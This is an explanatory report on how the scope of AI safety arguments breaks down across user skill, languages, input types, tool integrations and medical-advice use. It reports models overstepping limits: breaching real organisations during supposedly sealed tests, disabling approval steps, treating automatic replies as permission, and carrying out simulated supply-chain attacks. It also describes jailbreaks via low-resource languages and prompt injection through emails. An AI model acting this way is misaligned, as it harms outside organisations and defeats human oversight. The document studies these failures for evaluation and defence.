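Working alone, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using those models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. People in every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was, which is more dangerous than overestimating it when someone is deciding whether to call an ambulance.

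### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to see how often the models had named a relevant condition.

| Model | Named one when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the rate fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the person's final answer. More of the loss therefore occurred after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

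The first drop is partly due to what people told the models. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person added more symptoms later. A doctor would ask about missing symptoms, because patients may not know which ones matter. The models also responded inconsistently. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

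The second drop occurred when users chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions users listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users did only slightly better than they would have by picking from the suggestions at random. Telling users to check the answers would do little for people who can't tell which suggestions are correct.

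Tests without human users didn't predict these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions, while fewer than 20% of the people using them succeeded. Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their scores didn't predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

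The participants acted out written scenarios, so the trial doesn't show how people cope when they are frightened or in pain. People in a mental health crisis may find it even harder to explain what is wrong.

### Newer models and more knowledgeable users

Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and the three models they tested are now old. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical tests but say it is unclear whether people using them will do better too. Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with newer models and published the results. Anyone making a safety argument for a current chatbot therefore can't use the 34.5% as an estimate of its performance, but can't assume that a better model has solved the problem either.

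Newer studies answer only parts of this question. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested GPT-5.5 and two other models on questions about breathing problems, but no patients used the models. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three made major safety errors, particularly in urgent cases. The study concludes that its results don't show that patients can safely use the models unsupervised.

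People with medical training may benefit much more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with a model chose the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Students probably know better than the public which findings matter and whether a model's suggestion fits them. But the cases differed from Bean and colleagues' scenarios, so we can't tell from the two trials how much of the contrast is due to skill. To find out, researchers would need to give students and members of the public the same cases and the same model.

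### Writing the skill assumption

"Typical users" is too vague for a scope statement. A writer should name the skill level the argument assumes, test people who have it, and say whether overestimating or underestimating users' skill is the dangerous error. The table gives an example of each.

| | Misuse argument | Advice argument |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Attackers have no more than an undergraduate science education | Adults with no medical training can describe their symptoms and recognise when they need a doctor |
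| Dangerous error | Real attackers are more skilled | Real users are less skilled |
| Whom to test | The most skilled people the assumption allows, with safeguards off | The least skilled people the assumption allows, using the actual product |
| Result that counts against the argument | They succeed noticeably more often than similar people without the model | They choose the right response no more often than similar people without the model |

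Testing a product with people unlike its eventual users can greatly distort the results. Suppose an assistant gives 1 million medical answers, and 1,000 of them contain a dangerous error. Nurses who catch 90% of the errors would miss 100, while members of the public who catch only 20% would miss 800. At these invented rates, a company that tested its product with nurses and then released it to the public would underestimate the uncaught errors by a factor of eight.

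A general assistant needs both arguments, and an improvement that supports one can weaken the other. A developer could train its model to ask about missing information, rank its suggestions and point out doubtful figures. These changes should help patients who don't know what to mention or which answer to trust. They could also help a novice attacker overcome the same difficulties, so the developer would need to repeat its misuse tests before release.

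## Languages and input types the evidence covers

Developers often report a safety result as a fact about a model, without naming the language or type of input they tested. Anthropic's July 2026 summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5 reports "high harmless response rates on single-turn harmful requests". The overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the model "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than its predecessor. Neither statement mentions a language, so a clinic in Nairobi might take both as evidence about questions in Swahili.

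Most of the evidence is about English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that even widely used languages other than English got little attention. About half of the papers that studied only English never named the language, and only 5 of 24 system reports covered multilingual safety. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites another survey, in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were entirely in English. The gap is widest for low-resource languages, which have little text for training a model, though some, such as Javanese, have tens of millions of speakers. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review from August 2026, still finds very little research on these languages.

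### Why safeguards may not carry over

A model trained on little Javanese may misread a request in that language or fail to recognize that it is dangerous. Developers also concentrate safety training on a few languages, and translating the training data doesn't necessarily help. In *The Language Barrier* (2024), researchers translated one set of safety training data into several languages and trained a model on each version. The training reduced harmful answers when done in high-resource languages but made little or no difference when done in low-resource ones.

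*MPO* (2025) measured how strongly three small open models favoured a safe answer over an unsafe one, using 100 questions translated into each language tested. The preference was weaker in languages with less training data.

A model sometimes answers a request even though its internal activity marks the request as harmful. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that harmful requests could be identified from this activity even in languages where the model seldom refused. Adding a signal taken from high-resource languages to the activity of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, made it refuse again, though lower-resource languages needed a stronger signal. This suggests that developers could fix some of these failures without teaching the model much more of the language, but an integrator with access only to the finished product can't make such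 a change.

Translation can also change what a test measures. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, asked native speakers to rate 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations of requests from MultiJail, a widely used test set. About 11% had noticeable problems. In one translation, "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car", which any model can safely explain. Other translations were accurate but referred to things that mean little locally, such as the FBI or US Social Security numbers.

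A translated test set also omits harms that its English authors never thought of, such as a scam that imitates a local bank. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) argues that a safety classifier for Taiwanese Mandarin needs both local knowledge from its original training and translated safety examples.

### The joint testing exercise

According to *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), one team got past GPT-4's safeguards in 2023 by translating harmful requests into low-resource languages, and the team that built MultiJail found that same year that harmful answers were more likely in such languages. *All Languages Matter* (2023) tested four widely used models and also found more unsafe answers in languages other than English. ChatGPT did worst on questions that sounded harmless but described something physically dangerous.

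*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a later joint test by government AI safety institutes. The institutes gave two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 requests in each of ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The requests covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Native speakers checked the translations, and human annotators judged the answers.

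On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Results in every language were within about 10–15% of those in English. The gap was larger for jailbreaks, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. Both models handled privacy requests worse in English than in some other languages.

These figures can't support a safety argument for a current model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) first described the exercise in February 2025, so both models are now old. Vij and colleagues also ran the tests only once per language and used few annotators. One of the two models officially supported only English. It would still have replied to an integrator who used it for Telugu, but that use would have been outside the developer's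 stated limits.

### Where newer models have closed the gap

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 closed models in a total of 61 configurations. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares five language models. *LSR* (2026) covers West African languages.

| Study | Models | Languages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models | English and nine others, including Swahili and Javanese; 315 requests in each, repeated ten times | Unsafe answers to between 2.3% and 28.1% of requests; 22 of 61 configurations did worst in English |
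| Ma and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8, Grok 4.1 Fast | 18, including Hindi, Thai and Turkish | Safety scores from 77.5% for GPT-5.2 down to 46.0% for Grok |
| *LSR* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | English and four West African languages | About 90% of harmful requests refused in English, 35–55% in the others |

In Zhang and colleagues' test, the gap between English and other languages had nearly disappeared or reversed for some models. DeepSeek's models gave unsafe answers to only about 3% of requests overall and did worst in English. Grok's models also did worst in English, but their unsafe answer rates were much higher, at 22.0% for English requests and 12.3% for Bengali ones. A small language gap can therefore mean that the English safeguards are poor. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, although their overall rates were only 4.2% to 6.6%.

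MultiJail has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models on its requests. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a second public set, and 22 of 53 configurations again did worst in English.

Ma and colleagues report lower scores, but the 18 languages they tested don't include Swahili or any other sub-Saharan African language. GPT-5.2 scored 91.6% on their standard text tests and 77.5% on their multilingual test. The standard and multilingual tests contain different requests, so the 14-point difference doesn't measure the effect of language alone.

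The strongest evidence that the gap has disappeared therefore covers direct, typed requests to some closed models in the ten languages of MultiJail. The *LSR* results suggest that a large gap remains in West African languages for at least one widely used model. None of the three studies covers GPT-6 Astra.

### Misleading scores

Some models look safe in a language because they barely understand it. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined replies in Lao and Haitian Creole that models gave without using a search tool. For Qwen-2.5-3B, a very small model, only 22.2% of the Lao replies were refusals. In the rest, the model misunderstood the request or said it couldn't read the language. This kind of safety can disappear when a developer improves the model's Lao. Zhang and colleagues checked Grok's replies for the same problem and found it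 in only 2.2%, so it doesn't explain Grok's better results outside English.

Developers often use another language model to grade the answers, and it makes mistakes too. In the joint exercise, its grades differed from human annotators' on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. It often accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful information.

Suppose a model fails on 10% of requests in both English and Japanese, and the judge catches 95% of the English failures but only 60% of the Japanese ones. The measured failure rates will be 9.5% and 6%, so the model will look safer in Japanese. If the company also uses that judge to block harmful answers in the live product, it will miss the same failures there as in the test.

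A grader can also exaggerate a gap. *LSR* used a keyword-based grader, which can count an unusually worded refusal as a harmful answer. Vij and colleagues noticed that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to be indirect, because a blunt refusal would be impolite. Some of the drop that *LSR* reports may therefore come from the grader. *SomaliBench Eval* used a language model to sort replies into three classes, and a native speaker checked a sample of the labels.

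*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that most multilingual tests record only whether the model refuses. Even with accurate graders, these tests miss conversations in which the model agrees with a dangerous belief, such as a user's claim that they can stop taking their insulin.

### Images, speech, documents and video

Safeguards tested on typed text may not work on other inputs. A classifier that reads only typed messages can't see words in a photograph, for example, unless another program extracts them first. Ma and colleagues tested five models both on text alone and on images combined with text. Their summary gives both standard scores for four of them:

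| Model | Text only | Image and text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 68.0% |

Images didn't consistently lower the scores, but the two columns come from different tests. When Ma and colleagues used jailbreaks, GPT-5.2 scored 54.3% on text and 97.2% with images. The difference probably reflects the strength of the attacks more than the safety of images.

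OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra on forbidden requests that combine text with images. It generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse only on hateful content, and that difference was not statistically significant. These results are direct evidence about images, but a company that wants to accept voice messages still needs tests of speech.

The scope of those tests depends on how the product handles speech. Some products transcribe a message and pass the text to the model, so the text evidence still applies if the transcript is accurate. The company then has to measure transcription errors across accents and in noisy rooms, especially errors on words like "not" that reverse the meaning. Other products feed the audio directly to the model and need their own safety tests. The easiest method is to have a computer voice read the text tests aloud, but a clear synthetic voice sounds little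 like a frightened caller on a busy street. Speech can also cause harms that text tests don't cover, such as a model guessing someone's ethnicity from their accent.

Documents often mix text, tables and scanned pages, and may not be in the user's language. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, models responded to harmful requests after retrieving web pages in several languages. Depending on the page's language, harm rates ranged from 16.3% to 21.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 41.7% to 50.8% for GPT-4.1, so the choice of model mattered much more than the language.

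Ma and colleagues did not test speech or video as inputs, so a safety argument should treat both as untested unless there is separate evidence. Video combines pictures and sound over time, so a test on single frames can miss a danger that appears only in the sequence.

Mixed input can be dangerous even if each part is harmless. For example, a photograph of a medicine packet and the question "Can my baby have two of these?" are each harmless, but the right answer depends on both. A company that tests pictures and questions separately would not learn how its system responds to the combination.

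### Filling 800 cells

Suppose a company wants evidence for 20 languages, 4 input types (text, speech, images and documents) and 10 harm categories. It can picture the work as a grid:

20 × 4 × 10 = 800 cells

A test grid with 800 cells, 40 for each of 20 languages, needs 240,000 tests at 300 tests per cell. If a cell has no failures, its failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 2.4 million tests. Even with 300 tests per cell, a native speaker would need 400 hours to check the 12,000 answers in each language, at two minutes per answer.

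Even 240,000 tests without a failure, 300 in each of 800 cells, don't show that every cell's failure rate is below 1%. If every cell failed exactly 1% of the time, about 39 would still pass all 300 tests by luck. To be 95% confident about all the cells at once, the company can claim only that each cell's failure rate is below about 3.2%.

The grid also leaves out mixed inputs. Four input types can appear alone or together in 15 combinations, which raises the number of cells to 3,000. Messages that mix languages would add more cells.

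Few companies could test every combination of language and input type, so they must choose what to test. A random sample of real conversations shows the most common failures but contains few examples from less-used languages. If Swahili accounts for 0.5% of use, a sample of 10,000 conversations will include only about 50 in Swahili. Companies should set a minimum number of tests for each language, then weight the results by each language's share of real use when estimating total harm.

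Testing in two stages can save effort. With 30 tests in each of the 800 cells, or 24,000 in total, the company has about a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure in any given cell that fails 10% of the time. It can then use its remaining tests on the cells that failed and on the most severe harms. This finds the worst problems early, but if a cell gets only 30 tests and passes them all, the upper limit on its failure rate stays at about 10%.

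### Pooling related languages

A company can also combine test results from several languages. If it runs 100 tests each in Spanish, Portuguese and Italian and finds no failures, the 300 tests together put the average failure rate below about 1%. The 100 tests in each language put the rate for that language below only about 3%. The results are consistent with an assistant that fails 3% of the time in Italian and never in the other two, so the 1% limit applies to Italian only if the assistant fails at similar rates in all three languages.

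A small sample can't test that assumption well. A model that fails 2% of the time in a language has about a 13% chance of passing all 100 tests in it. Related languages also may not give similar results. Cantonese and Mandarin share much vocabulary, but in the joint exercise machine translation into Cantonese repeatedly produced Mandarin, and the models mixed up the two in their answers. The amount of training data and the model's measured ability in each language probably predict results better than shared ancestry does.

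Some evidence supports pooling results across harm categories. Zhang and colleagues found that models that refuse one kind of harmful request generally refuse others, though the pattern was weaker on their second test set. But requests about theft and weapons were among those that became unusually hard to handle safely in other languages, so a pooled figure could hide a problem with either.

Zhang and colleagues' statistical model is a compromise between pooling everything and treating each cell separately. It estimates the probability of a safe answer as:

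P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The other symbols are:

- θ, how safely the model behaves in general
- δ, an adjustment for that model in that language
- β, how hard the request is to handle safely in English
- γ, the general difficulty of the language
- τ, the extra difficulty of this particular request in this language
- α, how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones

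If α is 1, θ is 2, and the other values are zero, the probability of a safe answer is about 88%. A language difficulty of 0.5 lowers it to 82%. If the request is also unusually hard in that language, with τ at 1, the probability falls to 62%. The τ term matters most in the languages with the least data. In Javanese, 44% of the requests that Zhang and colleagues compared were harder than in English, after they allowed for the general difficulty of the language. The figure was 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages.

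The method was also tested on a language absent from its training data. It scored 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while simpler methods based on average rates for each language did no better than chance. The score measures how well the method ranks safe answers above unsafe ones. It doesn't show that the predicted failure rate is correct, because a method can rank every request correctly and still underestimate every risk. A company could therefore use these predictions to decide what to test first in Swahili, but not to claim that the failure rate in Swahili is below 1%.

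### Wording the limit

A scope statement should give the languages and input types together, because evidence for typed Spanish and for spoken English doesn't add up to evidence for spoken Spanish. Yong and colleagues want developers to add a disclaimer about languages they haven't tested. These hypothetical examples show how the wording could follow the evidence:

| Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|
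| 300 clean tests in typed Spanish | "Native speakers wrote and graded 300 harmful requests in typed Spanish. The assistant gave no harmful answers, so it probably fails on fewer than 1% of such requests." |
| Pooled tests | "We tested Portuguese with 100 requests and combined the results with Spanish and Italian. We assume that all three fail at similar rates." |
| Translated tests, graded by a language model | "We translated our English tests into Thai. Nobody has checked for local harms or measured the grader's errors in Thai." |
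| No tests | "The assistant can reply in Swahili, but we have not tested its safeguards in that language." |

Average performance across languages is of little use in either main kind of safety argument. Someone who asks for medical advice in Thai needs to know how the assistant performs in Thai. An attacker can use a translation program to try every language, so a misuse argument has to cover every language the model understands, including those the company doesn't offer. If each of 20 languages gives an attacker an independent 1% chance of success, trying them all gives about an 18% chance of at least one success.

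### People who speak an excluded language

Excluding a language from a safety argument can make the argument accurate while leaving that language's speakers unprotected. Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, describe a large gap in capability and safety between a few globally dominant languages and many others. If companies can exclude those other languages from their safety arguments, they have less reason to close the gap.

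If the company enforces the exclusion by blocking Swahili, Swahili speakers lose the assistant even for harmless tasks such as rewriting a letter. If it doesn't enforce it, they can keep using a product whose safeguards may work less well for them, and they are unlikely to have read the scope statement. Blocking is easier to defend where a wrong answer could injure someone. For everyday tasks, the better choice is probably to keep Swahili available, say clearly that the safeguards are untested in it, and begin testing with the most severe harms. A native speaker would need about 30 hours to grade 300 typed tests for each of three such harms, plus the time to write them.

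## Tools, integrations and test environments

Connecting a chat model to other software can make its safety argument false even if the model doesn't change. Suppose a company tests a model in a plain chat window, where people type questions and read the answers. It then puts the same model into an email assistant that reads an inbox and sends replies, and later into an agent that can also pay invoices. The table shows which claims from the first safety argument still hold after each step.

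| Claim | Chat window | Email assistant | Agent with payment rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reads each output before it has any effect | Holds | Holds only if the assistant saves drafts instead of sending them | Fails unless a person approves each payment |
| Instructions come only from the user | Holds unless the user pastes in someone else's text | Fails, because anyone can send an email | Fails, and a hostile invoice can now cost money |
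| Errors can be undone | Mostly holds, because the user can ignore a bad answer | Fails once an email has gone | Depends on the bank and on how soon someone notices |
| The model can't reach outside systems | Holds | Fails for every address it can write to | Fails for email and for the bank |
| The model refuses harmful requests that users type | Holds | Probably holds, but the new system prompt needs a retest | Same as for email |

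The office assistant in the earlier scope statement falls between the first two products. It can't send anything, but it searches the web, so it reads text written by strangers.

### What each connection changes

An approval step protects people only if a person answers the request and the model can't turn the step off. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a simulated case in which the model scheduled an automation after enabling every available action and disabling approval for each one. GPT-6 Astra produced 34 serious cases in 54,218 simulated tasks, or about one in 1,600, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At GPT-6 Astra's rate, an agent that handles 200 tasks a day would produce a serious case about every eight days.

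The reply to an approval request may also come from software. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated cybersecurity tests for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. In the ten scenarios that had caused the most problems in early testing, the model asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The software always sent the same automatic reply, which told the model to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs, the model treated this as permission. Automatic replies like this are common in tests of agents. An integrator who uses one to keep a product running can't claim that a person approves the product's actions.

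The assumption that instructions come from the user fails as soon as the model reads other people's text. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of an email together, and it may follow a sentence in the email as if the user had written it. Security researchers call planting instructions in this way prompt injection. For example, an invoice might say that the supplier's bank details have changed. A test in which honest users type their own requests gives no evidence about this risk, because the attacker isn't a user.

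Testing the parts of a product separately can also miss the risk. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. At a 50% success rate, an attacker who made three independent attempts would have a seven in eight chance of succeeding at least once.

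For errors that nobody can undo, an integrator can at least limit the damage:

Largest possible loss = limit per payment × payments per day × days until someone notices

If an agent can make up to 20 payments a day of up to £200 each, and someone notices a problem within three days, the agent can lose at most £12,000. If nobody notices for 90 days, it can lose up to £360,000. These maximums hold even if an attacker writes every instruction the agent follows, provided that the bank or another separate system enforces the payment limits. If the agent can change those limits in its own settings, they no longer cap the loss.

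A written instruction is a much weaker limit. In the same ten scenarios, Souly and colleagues added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Runs with the most severe behaviour fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. An 8% failure rate is still far too high for an agent that can reach a bank account, and with so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

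### When the test environment isn't isolated

Safety tests also depend on assumptions about context. Developers often turn safeguards off to measure what a model can do, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says this is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that this condition had not been met. Its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet.

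The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a piece of secret information on a fictional network. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But Irregular, an outside testing company, supplied the environment, and it did have internet access. Anthropic attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about it.

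The prompt made the mistake more dangerous. Realistic details are normal in these exercises, so a model that had been told it was offline could take a real company for part of the scenery. The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, but didn't stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted that its action would be a real attack if the internet were real, then concluded that it was in a simulation. Its action affected 15 real systems in about an hour, including one at a security company it didn't know existed.
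- An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic warns against reading much into the comparison, since the three models faced different exercises.

The two companies shared responsibility for checking the isolation, and Anthropic doesn't name anyone assigned to confirm it before the tests began. Either company could have found the open connection by checking every route to the internet before the tests, watching the logs during them or reading the transcripts more thoroughly. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. This is a sensible approach for any safety argument. Anthropic relied on the isolation when it turned the safeguards off, so it needed its own evidence that the isolation was real.

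Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that had led to a breach. A random sample of 1,000 would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six, so reading a sample of transcripts would have been a poor check. Trying to open an outside connection from each test machine is a better check because it doesn't depend on what a model does. Even the full review was incomplete. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's automated search missed a fourth incident, which the company disclosed in September. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents.

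The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic didn't start its review until 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test. The office of US Rep. Casar complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and has since resumed them with new rules for outside testers. Fortune (2026) reports that a new system scans a model's actions as it works, blocks anything that looks like an escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also now blocks most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

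Besides making these network changes, Anthropic has revised its view of the models. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their training to act as intended. In its September assessment, it said its pre-release checks had given no warning of "misalignment of this severity". It has added a deliberately misconfigured exercise to see what a model does when it can succeed only by breaking the rules.

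### When the tester leaves the internet on

AISI had a similar incident in the same month, but a different assumption was false. AISI's *Incident Report* says that its testers deliberately gave the models internet access so they could download tools, and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of 122 runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, partly because a volunteer maintainer of one targeted project refused a malicious change.

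The testers knew the models had internet access but wrongly assumed they would use it only for tools. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the models could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but the internet connection let them go beyond those limits. AISI now requires a specific reason for internet access and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also suggested that there was no permitted solution, so AISI is adding checks that each task can be solved as intended.

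An error in the environment can also distort a result without putting outsiders at risk. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models took control of a simulated company network in every completed run, 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The models had no internet access, but according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, a set-up error started both further inside the network than intended. The test therefore doesn't show whether they could have reached that starting point by themselves. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that nobody was defending the network during the test. AISI plans to test starting positions inside and outside the network separately.

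### Tested and deployed configurations

Souly and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, with its cyber classifiers off. They simulated everything the model could reach, so no real system was at risk. Each scenario was a hard cybersecurity challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. They measured how often the model carried out a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people use. It did so in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which they tested on fewer scenarios.

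| Statement | Does the test support it? |
|---|---|
| Without classifiers, the model sometimes attacks targets outside its task | Yes, in simulated challenges of this kind |
| It does so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, though its greater tendency to comment on signs of simulation may explain part of the rise |
| The public product does so in 29% of cybersecurity tasks | No. The classifiers were off, and the scenarios imitated past incidents |
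| The classifiers would stop it | No. Souly and colleagues think they would probably block much of the behaviour, but didn't test them |

If the classifiers block a share b of these attacks, the rate in the same scenarios with the classifiers on would be:

29% × (1 − b)

The 29% falls to 2.9% if the classifiers block 90% and to 0.29% if they block 99%. An integrator would need a measured value of b and separate evidence about its own tasks, which are probably very different from a cybersecurity exercise. The result is still useful because it shows how much depends on the classifiers. The 29% becomes relevant again if someone turns them off or supplies the model without them.

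Integrators can also overestimate the safeguards they add themselves. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) tested biology assistants in which an added filter ran after the supplier's own blocking. Two combinations seemed good at distinguishing hazardous requests from harmless ones. But when the layers were measured separately, the supplier's blocking accounted for a gain of 55.3 points, while the added filters contributed −4.3 and 0.0. An integrator who trusted its own filter and moved to a supplier without that blocking would have lost nearly all the protection. Tests can also overstate a filter's performance by giving it information that it wouldn't have in real use, according to *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026).

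Sometimes the tested system is safer or more capable than the one customers receive. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a language model that runs on the user's device. The vendor's published claims describe the model with a private add-on for particular tasks, but outside developers can build only on the basic model, so they can't check or rely on the claims.

Even an exact match between the tested and deployed systems can be temporary. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine model suppliers on their public information. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but only five document a way to stay on a fixed version. DeepSeek served several successive versions of its model under the name "deepseek-chat". None of the nine publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one in its safety documents. A supplier can also change the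 classifiers, system prompt or tools around a fixed version of the model. One person did the scoring, though a co-author audited the evidence.

### A checklist for someone else's safety evidence

The integrator has to compare the supplier's assumptions with the actual product, as with a car part built as a safety element out of context.

1. Get the model version, system prompt, tools and safeguards used in each test, and list every difference from the product.
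2. Find out which safeguards were on, who operates them and whether they cover the route by which the product reaches the model.
3. Check who wrote the text that the model read in the tests. If only users did, test the product with hostile emails, documents and web pages.
4. Ask how the testers confirmed that the environment matched its description, and whether they found any errors afterwards.
5. List every action the product can take, who approves it and whether anyone can undo it. Put the limits where the model can't change them.
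6. Use a fixed version if the supplier offers one, and ask for notice of changes to the safeguards as well as the model. Repeat the tests after each change.
7. Read the supplier's terms before testing. Abraham and Bucknall found clauses at six of the nine suppliers that restrict or may discourage independent tests.

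## When a general assistant is used for medical, legal and financial advice

A company can sell an assistant for drafting emails and planning trips, then find that people ask it about chest pain, court deadlines and pensions. The law reserves this kind of advice for licensed professionals or approved products. A safety argument that relies on tests of general tasks doesn't cover the assistant's use for such advice.

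The best figures are for health. Over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness in January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, and more than 300 million did by July, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Smithsonian Magazine's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Health Can Understand Users' Medical Data* reports that more than 5% of all messages to ChatGPT concern health care. The office assistant's scope statement allowed excluded purposes in at most 0.3% of conversations. If only one in ten of ChatGPT's health messages asked for a diagnosis or a dose, those alone would be 0.5% of its messages.

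There are far fewer public figures on legal and financial use than on medical use. US federal judges say that more people who represent themselves in court are using generative AI to draft and file papers, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, but this doesn't show how many people do so.

Offering a separate health product doesn't stop people from using the general assistant for health. In January, OpenAI gave a limited group of users a dedicated health space within ChatGPT. More than 70% of their health conversations still took place outside it, often because the subject came up while they were doing something else, such as planning meals. A safety argument that covered only the dedicated space would have missed most of these users' health conversations.

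### When software becomes a medical device

In the US, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, doesn't have to accept the maker's description of that intention. The eCFR's *§ 801.4 Meaning of intended uses* refers to the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the product's labelling. The FDA has long held that any relevant evidence can show this intent.

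OpenAI describes its health product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), a Petrie-Flom Center piece by two students, argues that this statement doesn't settle the product's intended use, because the FDA can also look at how customers use it and how its maker designed it. The students think diagnosis is part of the intended use if people predictably ask for diagnoses and nothing in the product stops them.

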